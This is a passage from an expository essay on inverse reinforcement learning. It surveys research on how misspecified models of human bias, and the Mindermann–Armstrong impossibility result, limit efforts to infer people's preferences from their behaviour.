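WebPPL itself has hardly changed for years. Its latest release, version 0.9.15, came out on April 1, 2019, according to GitPedia's *Webppl*, a June 2026 copy of the project's GitHub page, though ecosyste.ms's repository records show a later code change, the last one, in May 2024 and 160 open issues. A developer was still answering questions on WebPPL's mailing list in February 2024, and a University of Bologna course still used the language for examples in its *Introduction* (2023).

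The textbook maintainers' notes, which GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org* reproduces, describe WebPPL as no longer actively maintained. The maintainers have therefore frozen the site's copy of WebPPL at a 2019 build, along with the agent library and the other packages the examples need. They also keep copies of all the outside scripts and fonts on the site, so that the examples won't break when another website changes.

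So readers can still run the examples in a browser without installing anything. Using WebPPL on one's own computer takes more effort. Kjellerstrand, an experienced user who collects his models on *My WebPPL page*, says he had to switch to an old version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. He still prefers running his models locally to using the website because they often run faster. The maintainers warn that rebuilding the frozen version will probably also require an old copy of Node.

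## What happens when the assumed bias is wrong

So far, nearly every observer has considered the kind of agent that produced the behavior, even without knowing its discount rate or beliefs. An observer of real people can't count on doing so. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model of a person and the process that produced their behavior. Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, took up the problem in 2017 in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call IRL a promising way to learn human values but argue that it can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. An observer can misunderstand what a person can do, what they know, or what they are planning.

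### Actions, information and plans

If an observer wrongly thinks a person could have done something, it may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid doing it. For example, an observer who doesn't know that a lift is out of order might conclude that everyone in the building strongly prefers the stairs.

Inferring preferences from video is harder because video doesn't come divided into states and actions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a film of two pilots, in which an action may be as slight as a nod or a nudge of the controls. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, the observer has to decide whether the blow is evidence of his values. Software that labels the blow as an action treats it as such evidence, and more footage can't correct this because film doesn't show the mental process behind a reflex. Clicks and scrolls on a website are easier to record, but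 they leave out people who rarely use a computer and provide little evidence of preferences over physical activities.

In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples of mistakes about information, someone walks to a closed cafe, much as Carl walks to the noodle shop. In another, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe the drug works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. Allowing for false beliefs doesn't cover every case. A person who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it is hard to describe as a POMDP agent, since such an agent remembers everything it has observed. An observer who assumes the person is a POMDP agent might conclude that they like resetting passwords.

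Long-term plans make inference difficult, partly because internet companies have short records of many people but few records that follow one person through a whole plan. Steinhardt and Evans compare this with election polls that question different people each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Even a long record of one person's online life has gaps. It may show a student reading course notes on most days but not the exam or internship that the reading was for.

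### Why good prediction does not protect the preference

Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. As Steinhardt and Evans point out, a model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but small errors elsewhere in the model might bring its accuracy below 99%.

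The same thing can happen when the observer compares probabilities. Suppose the first model gives each of the 99 boring days a probability of 0.99, and the last day 0.01. The second model includes the goal but is slightly too uncertain about the details, so it gives each of the 100 days a probability of 0.94. The record is then about 1.8 times as probable under the first model, so an observer who started with even odds would favor the wrong explanation. If the second model gave each day 0.95 instead, the observer would favor it.

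One can object that real behavior contains more detail than this. Someone who studies for an exam studies differently from someone who reads for pleasure, and a model that includes the exam should predict these differences. Steinhardt and Evans find the objection reasonable, but they note that a similar expectation failed in language modeling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet the programs that best predicted the next word treated text as a plain sequence.

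The wrong model fails once circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, it predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task. But a model can predict well across many different circumstances and still have the wrong preference. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well in many kinds of imagined situations. They conclude that standard IRL would get his values wrong even with unlimited data from random situations, and an impossibility theorem formalizes this point. Choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period may be better evidence, but Steinhardt and Evans considered it an open problem to turn that idea into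 a safe and practical algorithm.

### The donut walk with the wrong discount rate

Alice's walk shows how large such an error can be when the observer has the right kind of bias but the wrong amount. In the earlier arithmetic, she set out for the cafe and stopped for a donut, which with k = 1 implied 1.5D < V < 3D. For any k, the two conditions are

D(1 + 5k)/(1 + 3k) < V < D(1 + 2k)

If the observer assumes k = 3 when the true value is 1, the range becomes

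1.6D < V < 7D

| Assumed k | Inferred value of the cafe |
|---|---|
| 0 | no value fits |
| 0.5 | 1.4D to 2D |
| 1 (true) | 1.5D to 3D |
| 3 | 1.6D to 7D |

The lower limit hardly changes, because it depends on a choice made when both meals were far away. The upper limit depends on what Alice did at the door, where k matters most. An observer who thinks she is very impatient can believe that she loves the cafe and gave in anyway. If this observer considers all values in the range equally likely, its average estimate is 4.3D, compared with 2.25D for an observer who knows the true k. The first observer would conclude that Alice gets more out of one cafe meal than three donuts on three different days, and the second would conclude the opposite.

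Assuming too little impatience can instead exclude the true value. If the cafe is really worth 2.5D, the range for k = 0.5 doesn't contain that value, while the range for k = 3 does.

More data would narrow these ranges, but the narrower ranges might not contain the true values. Suppose the cafe is worth 2D, and the observer places Alice at many points along the street and finds that she prefers the cafe when she is more than one step from the donut store, and the donut when she is closer. If the observer assumes k = 3, it will infer that the cafe is worth 2.5D. It will then predict every choice on this street correctly, even though it overestimates the cafe's value by 25%. The error would show up on a street where the cafe was six steps beyond the donut store instead of two. Four steps from the donut store, Alice would prefer the donut, but the observer would predict the cafe.

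Getting Alice's type wrong can be worse. An observer who assumes she is Sophisticated concludes from her path alone that V is less than 1.75D, since otherwise she would have made the detour. This rules out the true value of 2D, even though the observer has the right k and knows that she is prone to temptation.

### Two systems instead of a discount curve

Hyperbolic discounting is one model of temptation. In another, which psychologists and economists also use, a fast, automatic system 1 competes with a slow, deliberate system 2. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) extends this model to MDPs and tests what IRL infers from such an agent's behavior.

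His agent chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0. System 2, which is on a diet, values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. System 2 makes the choice, but it pays a price for overruling system 1, in proportion to what system 1 gives up:

value of an action = r₂(action) − ψ × [r₁(system 1's favorite) − r₁(action)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards, and ψ is the penalty for self-control. The donut is worth −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so the agent eats kale only if ψ is at most 2. If it chooses today what to eat tomorrow, both systems discount the meal, but system 1 discounts it more, so choosing kale takes less self-control. With Peysakhovich's discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the limit on ψ rises to 3.3. An agent with ψ = 3 therefore eats a donut now and orders kale for tomorrow, much as a hyperbolic discounter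 would.

Peysakhovich then placed the two foods in a grid world and set ψ to 5. The agent walks around the donut to reach the kale, but eats the donut if it starts near it. He generated 50 noisy paths from every starting square and gave each IRL method the true discount factors. Standard IRL, which assumes a single rational planner, inferred that the agent liked donuts, because no other reward explained why it ate them when they were near. An assistant that relied on this result would offer the agent a donut rather than no food, although system 2 prefers no food.

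IRL with the correct two-system model found that only system 1 liked donuts. Peysakhovich also tried two-system models that were slightly wrong. A naive system 1 expects to get its way from the next step on, while a foreseeing one expects system 2 to keep interfering. An observer that assumed a foreseeing system 1 still ranked the foods correctly when the real one was naive. But an observer that assumed a naive system 1 when the real one was foreseeing made the same error as the rational model, so it gained nothing from knowing that two systems were in conflict.

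An inference is "correct" here if it agrees with system 2, which Peysakhovich assumes holds the agent's true preferences. All the agents were simulated, so the experiment can't show which model describes people.

### What a long session reveals

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply the same two-system idea to social media. They compare a platform to a host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A platform that treats time spent as a sign of enjoyment is like a host who always refills the bowl. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from its model of the user and not from greed.

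In the model, a user views items one after another. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next one whether or not system 2 wants to. The expected session length and the expected net utility to system 2 are

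length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 foresees all this and stays away if the utility would be negative. As an illustration, let v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5:

| Moreishness p | Items viewed | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero utility.

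A session of three items could also come from better content. With p = 0 and q = 2/3, the user again views three items on average but gets a utility of 6 instead of 3. The platform can't distinguish these cases by session length. Engagement is a fair guide to the user's utility only under conditions that the platform doesn't observe, for example when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

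Kleinberg and colleagues make the useful suggestion of using surveys to check the assumption that links behavior to preference. Companies can collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, but they may need only enough to learn whether their content is more like chips or more like salad. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the row with p = 0.5, users wanted two items and viewed three. These results come from a model, without user data, and depend on taking system 2's judgment as the user's real preference, as Peysakhovich does.

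### Biased people can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that bias can also help an observer infer a person's reward function, provided the observer models the bias correctly. They used simulated people because experimenters can't look up a real person's reward function to check the inference.

Chan and colleagues built each bias by changing one part of the equation that a planner uses to value its options. The biases included short planning horizons, hyperbolic discounting, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and ordinary softmax noise. They tested the biases in 20 small random MDPs, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. After watching up to 30 steps, the observer computed an exact posterior, which they scored by log loss. This loss is lower when the observer gives the true reward a higher probability. For every bias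 except one based on loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias led to better inferences than perfect rationality did.

The simplest explanation comes from a case proved in the paper. Suppose one action is worth θ, which may be 1, 2, 3 or more, and the other is worth nothing. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, so an observer learns nothing about how large θ is. A softmax chooser with α = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. An observer who knows α and watches for long enough can infer θ from these frequencies.

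A simulation of a driver merging between two cars gave a similar result. The driver had one of four levels of concern for speed, and the observer knew how many steps ahead the driver planned.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The last column converts the published losses into probabilities. The four rewards were equally likely at the start, so the observer gave each one 25% before watching. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Those with shorter horizons left the road to overtake if they cared about speed enough, and this worse driving gave the observer better evidence of their preferences.

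The gain depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues' observer wrongly assumed softmax choice with α = 10, its inferences about biased people could be less accurate than its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their horizon. The softmax observer infers that the near reward can't be much smaller than the far one, even though the person never considered the far one.

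A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the softmax observer. So did one that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and steep exponential discounting. However, the softmax observer in these comparisons had a fixed α of 10, which assumes that people choose carefully. Part of its failure may come from overconfidence, and an observer with a lower α might have done better.

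### Fitting the noise level instead

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested this possibility in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (AAAI 2023). Their observer keeps the softmax model but estimates α from the person's behavior. It first watches the person pursue four known goals, with five pieces of feedback for each, and picks the α that fits best. It then uses that α to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

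Ghosal and colleagues compared fitting α with fixing it at 1 and with using a perfect model of the bias. They measured regret, the reward a robot loses by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. When simulated people gave demonstrations in a grid world, fitting α reduced regret for short-sighted people and for people who judge an experience mainly by its best moment. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Even where fitting helped, the perfect model often did much better.

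Part of the explanation is whether the fitted α carries over to new rewards. For short-sighted people, the best α was nearly the same whatever the reward, but for optimists it varied more. Even when softmax choice described the behavior well, as it did with extreme short-sightedness (a discount factor of 0.1), the reward could be hard to identify because many different rewards fit about equally well.

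"Inferring the Preferences of Ignorant and Time-Inconsistent Agents" also found that setting α too low is safer than setting it too high. In the diner example from the first section, the two candidate utility functions differ by 1 for each meal, so one mistaken choice multiplies the odds against the true preference by eᵅ. That factor is about 1.1 when α is 0.1, 2.7 when α is 1, and 22,000 when α is 10. If the diner never makes a mistake, a low α only slows the learning.

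A small study with seven people supported the method. The researchers deliberately made the grid world hard to control by letting moves slip, while comparing two paths was easy. Fitting α improved the inferences from people's demonstrations but made no difference for their comparisons, where they made few mistakes. Fitting α helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to show how often this would work, and the researchers had told them which goals to pursue in the calibration tasks.

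The smoker shows why the choice of calibration task matters. If the observer fits α to his lunches, which he chooses carefully, it will treat each cigarette as strong evidence that he prefers smoking. If it instead fits α to days when it knows he wants to abstain but smokes every time, the best α is zero. The observer then avoids a confident mistake but still doesn't learn what he wants.

### How small an error has to be

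No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether inferring a reward from a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one result that suggests it doesn't and one that suggests it does. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the person's actions are under their true policy than under the assumed one.

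The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a throttle anywhere between 0 and 1. For any assumed model and any set of observations, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. In their example, the true reward favors actions near 0, but the person has a bizarre attraction to a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the person's policy hardly differs from the assumed one. But if the only recorded action is 1, the observer infers the opposite of the person's true preference.

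As Hong and colleagues say, this person is contrived, because the bias sits exactly on the recorded actions. Their positive result excludes such cases by requiring that the probability of each action vary with the reward in a regular way. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises must not become attractive again as it rises further. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

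The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the assumed reward moves away from the best one. It matters as much as the accuracy of the model. In a single softmax choice with α = 1, where the unknown is the difference in reward between two options, 2/c is at least 10 if the person picks the better option 73% of the time and at least 202 if they pick it 99% of the time. The guarantee is therefore weak when behavior is highly predictable. In the boring-task example, two very different rewards fit almost equally well, so c would be close to zero, and even a small error in the model could accompany a large error about what the person values.

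Their bound for short-sightedness is also very loose. Suppose a grid world has five actions and rewards of up to 4, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the person's is 0.9. The bound on the KL divergence is then 1,600. In the grid worlds that Hong and colleagues tested, the inferred reward had to lie between 1 and 4, so its squared error could never exceed 9. The theorem shows that better models should help, but not how good a model has to be.

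In experiments with three grid worlds and three versions of Lunar Lander, small errors in the model of behavior went with small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. These players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that assumed near-optimal play was wrong about where they were trying to land. As the researchers blended more of the imitated behavior into the observer's model, its estimate of the intended landing spot improved steadily.

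This was a favorable way to improve a model, because each blend contained more of the right answer. A researcher who guesses at a bias can't be sure of improving the model, because replacing rational planning with hyperbolic discounting may describe some people more accurately and others less accurately.

### When a rough bias model helps

These results conflict less than they seem to. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a rough model of bias beat softmax when the person had that kind of bias and the softmax model strongly assumed that people choose carefully. In Ghosal and colleagues' study, a softmax model with a fitted α did better than one with a default value, but usually still did much worse than the perfect model. Neither study compared a rough bias model with a fitted softmax model, which is the choice a designer would most likely face.

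A rough model of a bias does worse when the person doesn't have that bias. Suppose Dana is consistent, likes donuts better than the cafe, and walks straight to the only donut store. The observer has seen only this walk and considers every value of the cafe between 0 and 10 donuts equally likely. If it assumes that Dana is Naive with k = 3, the walk only rules out cafe values above 7 donuts, so it gives a probability of 6/7, or 86%, that she prefers the cafe. With k = 1, the probability is still 67%. An observer that assumed consistency and little noise would correctly conclude that she prefers donuts. A program that assumed everyone was Naive in order to help people like Alice would keep sending Dana to the cafe.

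Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had a partial safeguard against this because their prior included consistent agents as well as biased ones. If Dana passed up chances to commit herself to the cafe, or chose donuts for next week as well as for today, the consistent explanation would become more probable. But this works only if the prior includes an agent close to the real person and the data are sufficient to distinguish that agent from the others. When either condition is in doubt, a softmax model with a low α is the more cautious choice. It may leave the observer unsure about Alice, but it is less likely to make the observer confidently wrong about Dana.

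## The proof that behavior alone cannot separate preferences from biases

The observers in the previous section went wrong because they had the wrong model of the person. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved that an observer can't determine both the model and the preferences from behavior alone, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

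### One cake eater, four explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. All of the person's biases belong to the planner. If π is the policy that the observer sees, a pair fits when

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and has to find both p and R. Suppose Emma can choose cake or fruit every day and always eats the cake. At least four pairs fit (the numbers are an illustration):

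| Explanation | Reward R | Planner p |
|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Cake 1, fruit 0 | Takes the best option |
| Anti-rational cake-hater | Cake −1, fruit 0 | Takes the worst option |
| No preferences | 0 for everything | Takes cake whatever the reward |
| Tempted dieter | Cake 4 at once and −7 the next day, fruit 0 | Discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 |

At the table, the dieter values cake at 4 − 7/2 = 0.5, so she eats it, although its undiscounted value is −3. An assistant should serve cake to the cake-lover and fruit to the cake-hater and the dieter.

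Observing more of Emma's choices does not rule out the cake-lover explanation. Suppose she orders fruit whenever she chooses a day ahead. This fits the dieter, for whom tomorrow's cake is worth 4/2 − 7/3 ≈ −0.33, but not the cake-lover in the table, who would have ordered cake. The observer can make the cake-lover explanation fit by assigning a reward of 1 to eating cake today and 1 to ordering fruit for tomorrow. The same method works for any behavior. If the observer assigns 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward will do exactly what the person does.

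The first theorem in the paper is more general. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof only needs a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

Suppose Emma may like cake, hate it or not care, and she chooses once between cake and fruit. A planner assigns one of these two choices to each of the three possible rewards, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners. For each reward, four of the eight lead to cake. A Bayesian observer who considers all eight equally likely expects Emma to choose cake with a probability of one half whatever she wants, so the observer learns nothing about her preferences from seeing her eat it.

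Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in IRL. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves behavior unchanged, but this is harmless because the ranking of outcomes also stays the same. Watching a rational person in more environments can resolve some other ambiguities, but not the one between preferences and biases, because the observer in the theorem already knows everything the person would do. Mindermann and Armstrong compare their result to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. The title of Evans's earlier grant used the same distinction, describing the goal as learning "Ought", not "Is".

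The possible loss is large. Suppose an assistant chooses Emma's dessert, and each dessert's reward lies between −1 and 1. If it always serves cake, the loss could be 2, because she may rate cake at −1 and fruit at 1. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 1. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general result by Everitt and colleagues that, if the true reward could be anything, no policy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible loss.

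### Why short descriptions do not pick the sensible pair

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. An observer might do the same with planners and rewards. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take any pair that fits. A program can get the behavior from it by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a few extra symbols.
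2. Take the behavior. A few more symbols turn it into a planner that ignores its reward, and the program adds a reward of zero. Another short addition produces the repaired cake-lover, whose reward is 1 for whatever she does. Mindermann and Armstrong call such pairs degenerate.
3. Combine the two steps. Any pair that fits leads to a degenerate pair at a small fixed cost, c:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c

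This also holds for the shortest pair, so the degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum length. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds little length and leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. So for every sensible account of what Emma wants, another of similar length says she wants the opposite.

The constant c depends on the programming language, not the person. In most languages the steps above are short. Picking the highest reward, for example, takes a loop and a comparison. But someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one with a small c. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

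Even a small c doesn't make two pairs equally probable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. The proof limits how much simplicity can favor the sensible pair, but it doesn't show that simplicity favors a degenerate one. That would require the sensible pair to be considerably longer than the degenerate pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it is, but they state this only as a conjecture.

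Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a sensible pair has to specify which behavior is biased and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must include the size of this error for each product and person. A degenerate pair doesn't need this information, because a person with no preferences never makes a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong also doubt that behavior contains the missing information, since people disagree about what is rational. One study they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways.

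One objection is that the shortest program for Emma's behavior may compute what she wants and then apply her biases, perhaps because her brain does something similar. A degenerate pair would then have to contain the sensible pair plus a few extra symbols, so the sensible pair would be the shortest. The proof does not rule this out. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate it from preferences, but they admit that this is not proof. Even if the objection is right, it offers little practical help, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the sensible pair might be shorter by only a few bits.

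Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. In an appendix, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers measuring simplicity by a program's length plus its running time. A planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the behavior it copies, so it remains among the best candidates. Requiring only a simple reward still allows the agent with no preferences, and requiring only a simple planner still allows the repaired cake-lover. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude both, but an observer could satisfy this requirement by using one of these explanations for half of all situations and the other for the rest.

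### The assumptions that Evans and colleagues had made

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions. The follow-up post *Normative assumptions* defines these as assumptions that can distinguish pairs that produce the same policy. People often agree about which of their neighbors' choices are mistakes. Since the theorem applies to people too, Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behavior.

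The 2016 model of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman already contained several:

| Assumption in the model | Effect on the explanations of Emma's behavior |
|---|---|
| The noise parameter α is never negative | Excludes the cake-hater who takes the worst option |
| Utilities drive choices through softmax | Makes daily cake very unlikely if she has no preferences |
| The only systematic errors are false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting | Keeps the dieter but leaves out, for example, pure habit |
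| Priors are uniform within fixed limits | Excludes extreme utilities and discount rates |
| Undiscounted utility is the preference | Decides that the dieter really prefers fruit |

The first row involves an assumption that is easy to miss because nearly everyone would make it. The model assumes that α is positive, but Emma's choices can't show this, because reversing the signs of both α and the utilities leaves every softmax probability unchanged.

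Evans and colleagues acknowledged that learning preferences requires assumptions about how they relate to behavior. The theorem doesn't show that their assumptions were wrong. Within their limited set of agents, more data, such as what someone orders for tomorrow, can distinguish a cake-lover from a dieter. But no amount of behavior could have justified choosing that set. The theorem also makes their experiments with human judges look more reasonable, because if people's shared assumptions define what counts as a sensible explanation, comparing the model with people's judgments is a natural test. That test can't show whether the shared assumptions are right.

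### Christiano's easy problem

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion, without a theorem, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because it removes all the practical difficulties, but he considers the general case wide open.

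Christiano's main argument is that a more accurate model of a human expert is always better if an AI system only has to match the expert, but isn't enough if the system has to do better. A perfectly accurate model leads only to perfect imitation, which in Emma's case means serving cake every day. To do better than the person, the system needs to know which choices were mistakes. That knowledge comes from the model of error, which Christiano therefore calls "the main affair". Predictive accuracy gives no guidance on the error model, because it doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

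He also doubts that anyone can simply write down the error model. Human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, and describing how they depart from rational pursuit of fixed goals may be as hard as describing all of human behavior. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimizing is something like reproductive success, rather than the preferences researchers want to infer.

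Christiano grants that the method works for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple error model is enough. He doubts that it would extend to designing a city or running a company. The walks to the cafe and the donut store are also narrow tasks, so the method's success on them is compatible with his argument.

### Structured priors, stated preferences and brains

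One reply is that a few simple assumptions may be enough to separate preferences from biases. In the comments on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a shorter account of the result, a reader proposed assuming that people are much better than chance at getting what they want. Someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich, the reader argued, probably didn't want to stab himself. This rule would exclude Emma the cake-hater. Armstrong agreed that such rules remove many bad candidates, but he thought that adding enough rules to leave only good candidates would amount to writing the right reward by hand. Another commenter warned that the rules could also be false. If people's actions are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, the first reader's rule implies that they want that future.

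The disagreement is about how accurate the inference has to be. For Emma's choice of dessert, an approximate reward and two or three rules would probably be enough. The case for a few simple rules is much weaker for a system that would optimize the inferred reward without supervision in every part of a person's life.

The observer could also ask Emma. If she says she regrets the cake, and the observer assumes that stated regret is accurate, the dieter becomes the best explanation. *Normative assumptions* discusses this approach but notes that people sometimes lie or mislead. What Emma says is also part of her behavior, so it can be fitted by a degenerate pair in which she is a rational cake-lover who also values saying she regrets cake. Most people would find that absurd, which suggests they already trust stated regret to some extent. But statements can change for minor reasons. Mindermann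 and Armstrong cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's answers about their values, and another study in which people sometimes changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument.

Evidence about the brain could help because the theorem represents a person only by the action they take in each situation, and different mental processes can produce the same actions. Another appendix to the paper gives the example of a poker player with a very strong hand who must call or fold. Her opponent, whom she may be trying to seduce, has been betting confidently. If she calculates from the cards that she will probably win, calling shows that she wants the money. If she judges from his confidence that she will probably lose, calling shows that she wants him to win. Examining how she estimated her chances would reveal which she wants.

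This works only if the observer can tell what each part of the calculation means, which is much harder in a brain than in a labeled program. Even a fully understood program may not reveal the agent's preferences. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a different button. The agent's complete program is consistent with the outsider having coerced it, freed it from a constraint or changed what it enjoys.

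Christiano thinks cognitive science might eventually provide an answer but will more likely show that the question wasn't well defined. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a similar view, disputing that utility functions can represent human preferences, partly because people construct preferences instead of merely revealing them. If so, there may be no single correct pair for Emma.

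### A patient agent that seems impatient

One alternative to the tempted dieter is much more plausible than the cake-hater. In *Myopia and Discounting* (2017), Gabaix and Laibson model an agent that cares about the future as much as the present but can't foresee it clearly. The agent estimates what a later reward will be worth by imagining it, and its error grows with the delay. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine this noisy estimate with what such rewards are usually worth, relying more on the usual value when the estimate is noisier.

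Suppose the usual value is zero and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay t. If a reward is really worth u, the agent's average estimate is

u/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic discount formula, but k now measures how quickly the agent's foresight gets worse. Here k is the variance that each period of delay adds to the error, divided by the variance of rewards in the agent's prior. The agent's individual estimates vary, but on average it shows the same reversal between $100 and $110 as the hyperbolic discounter.

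Emma's behavior fits this explanation too. On average, she sees tomorrow's harm of 7 as only 3.5, so she eats cake now but orders fruit for tomorrow. The assistant should still favor fruit, since the harm counts in full under both models. An observer who wrongly assumed hyperbolic discounting could therefore infer the right utilities but might offer the wrong help. A tempted dieter may need someone to keep cake out of the house, while a patient person with poor foresight needs better information.

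Some behavior can separate the two explanations. According to Gabaix and Laibson, their agents act like Naive discounters and don't want to commit themselves, so they wouldn't take Beth's detour. The agents should also become more patient with experience or more time to think. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study of monkeys that seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but showed very little discounting in a similar foraging task. This suggests the monkeys had trouble understanding the abstract task, though it doesn't show how much human impatience has the same cause. Gabaix and Laibson expect poor foresight and present bias to coexist.

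### When the observer already knows the bias

Knowing the planner would remove the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong described, but another would remain. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied observers who know both the agent's discount function and how it plans. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the later benefit 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth only −16 + 30/2 = −1.

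A Naive agent therefore buys the membership and goes home, while a Sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home and buys nothing. Skalse and Abate also define a "resolute" agent, which sticks to its original plan and exercises.

Suppose the observer knows that the agent is Naive, with softmax choice and a known α, and has unlimited data on what it does at this gym. The choice probabilities reveal that buying is worth 1 more than going home and that exercising is worth 1 less. A very different set of rewards produces the same two numbers:

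| | Buying | Exercising | Later benefit | Exercise and benefit together, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1 | −16 | 30 | 14 |
| Alternative rewards | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

An agent with the alternative rewards enjoys buying a membership and gets nothing from exercise. It makes every choice with the same probability as the original agent. But a program designed to remove the effect of discounting should encourage the original agent to exercise and leave the other alone.

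Skalse and Abate consider environments where each episode must end within a fixed number of steps. They prove that in nearly all of them, for any true reward function, another reward function produces the same behavior but calls for a different policy if the next step's reward gets a different weight. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman change this weight when they treat undiscounted utility as the preference. The theorem doesn't depend on time inconsistency, so it also covers an exponential discounter if the observer wants to know what would be best at another discount rate.

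The theorem shows that a misleading alternative exists, but not that a sensible prior would favor it. It also concerns behavior in one environment at a time, and the two agents could behave differently in another. At a gym where the benefit came immediately, for example, the original agent would want to exercise and the alternative agent wouldn't.

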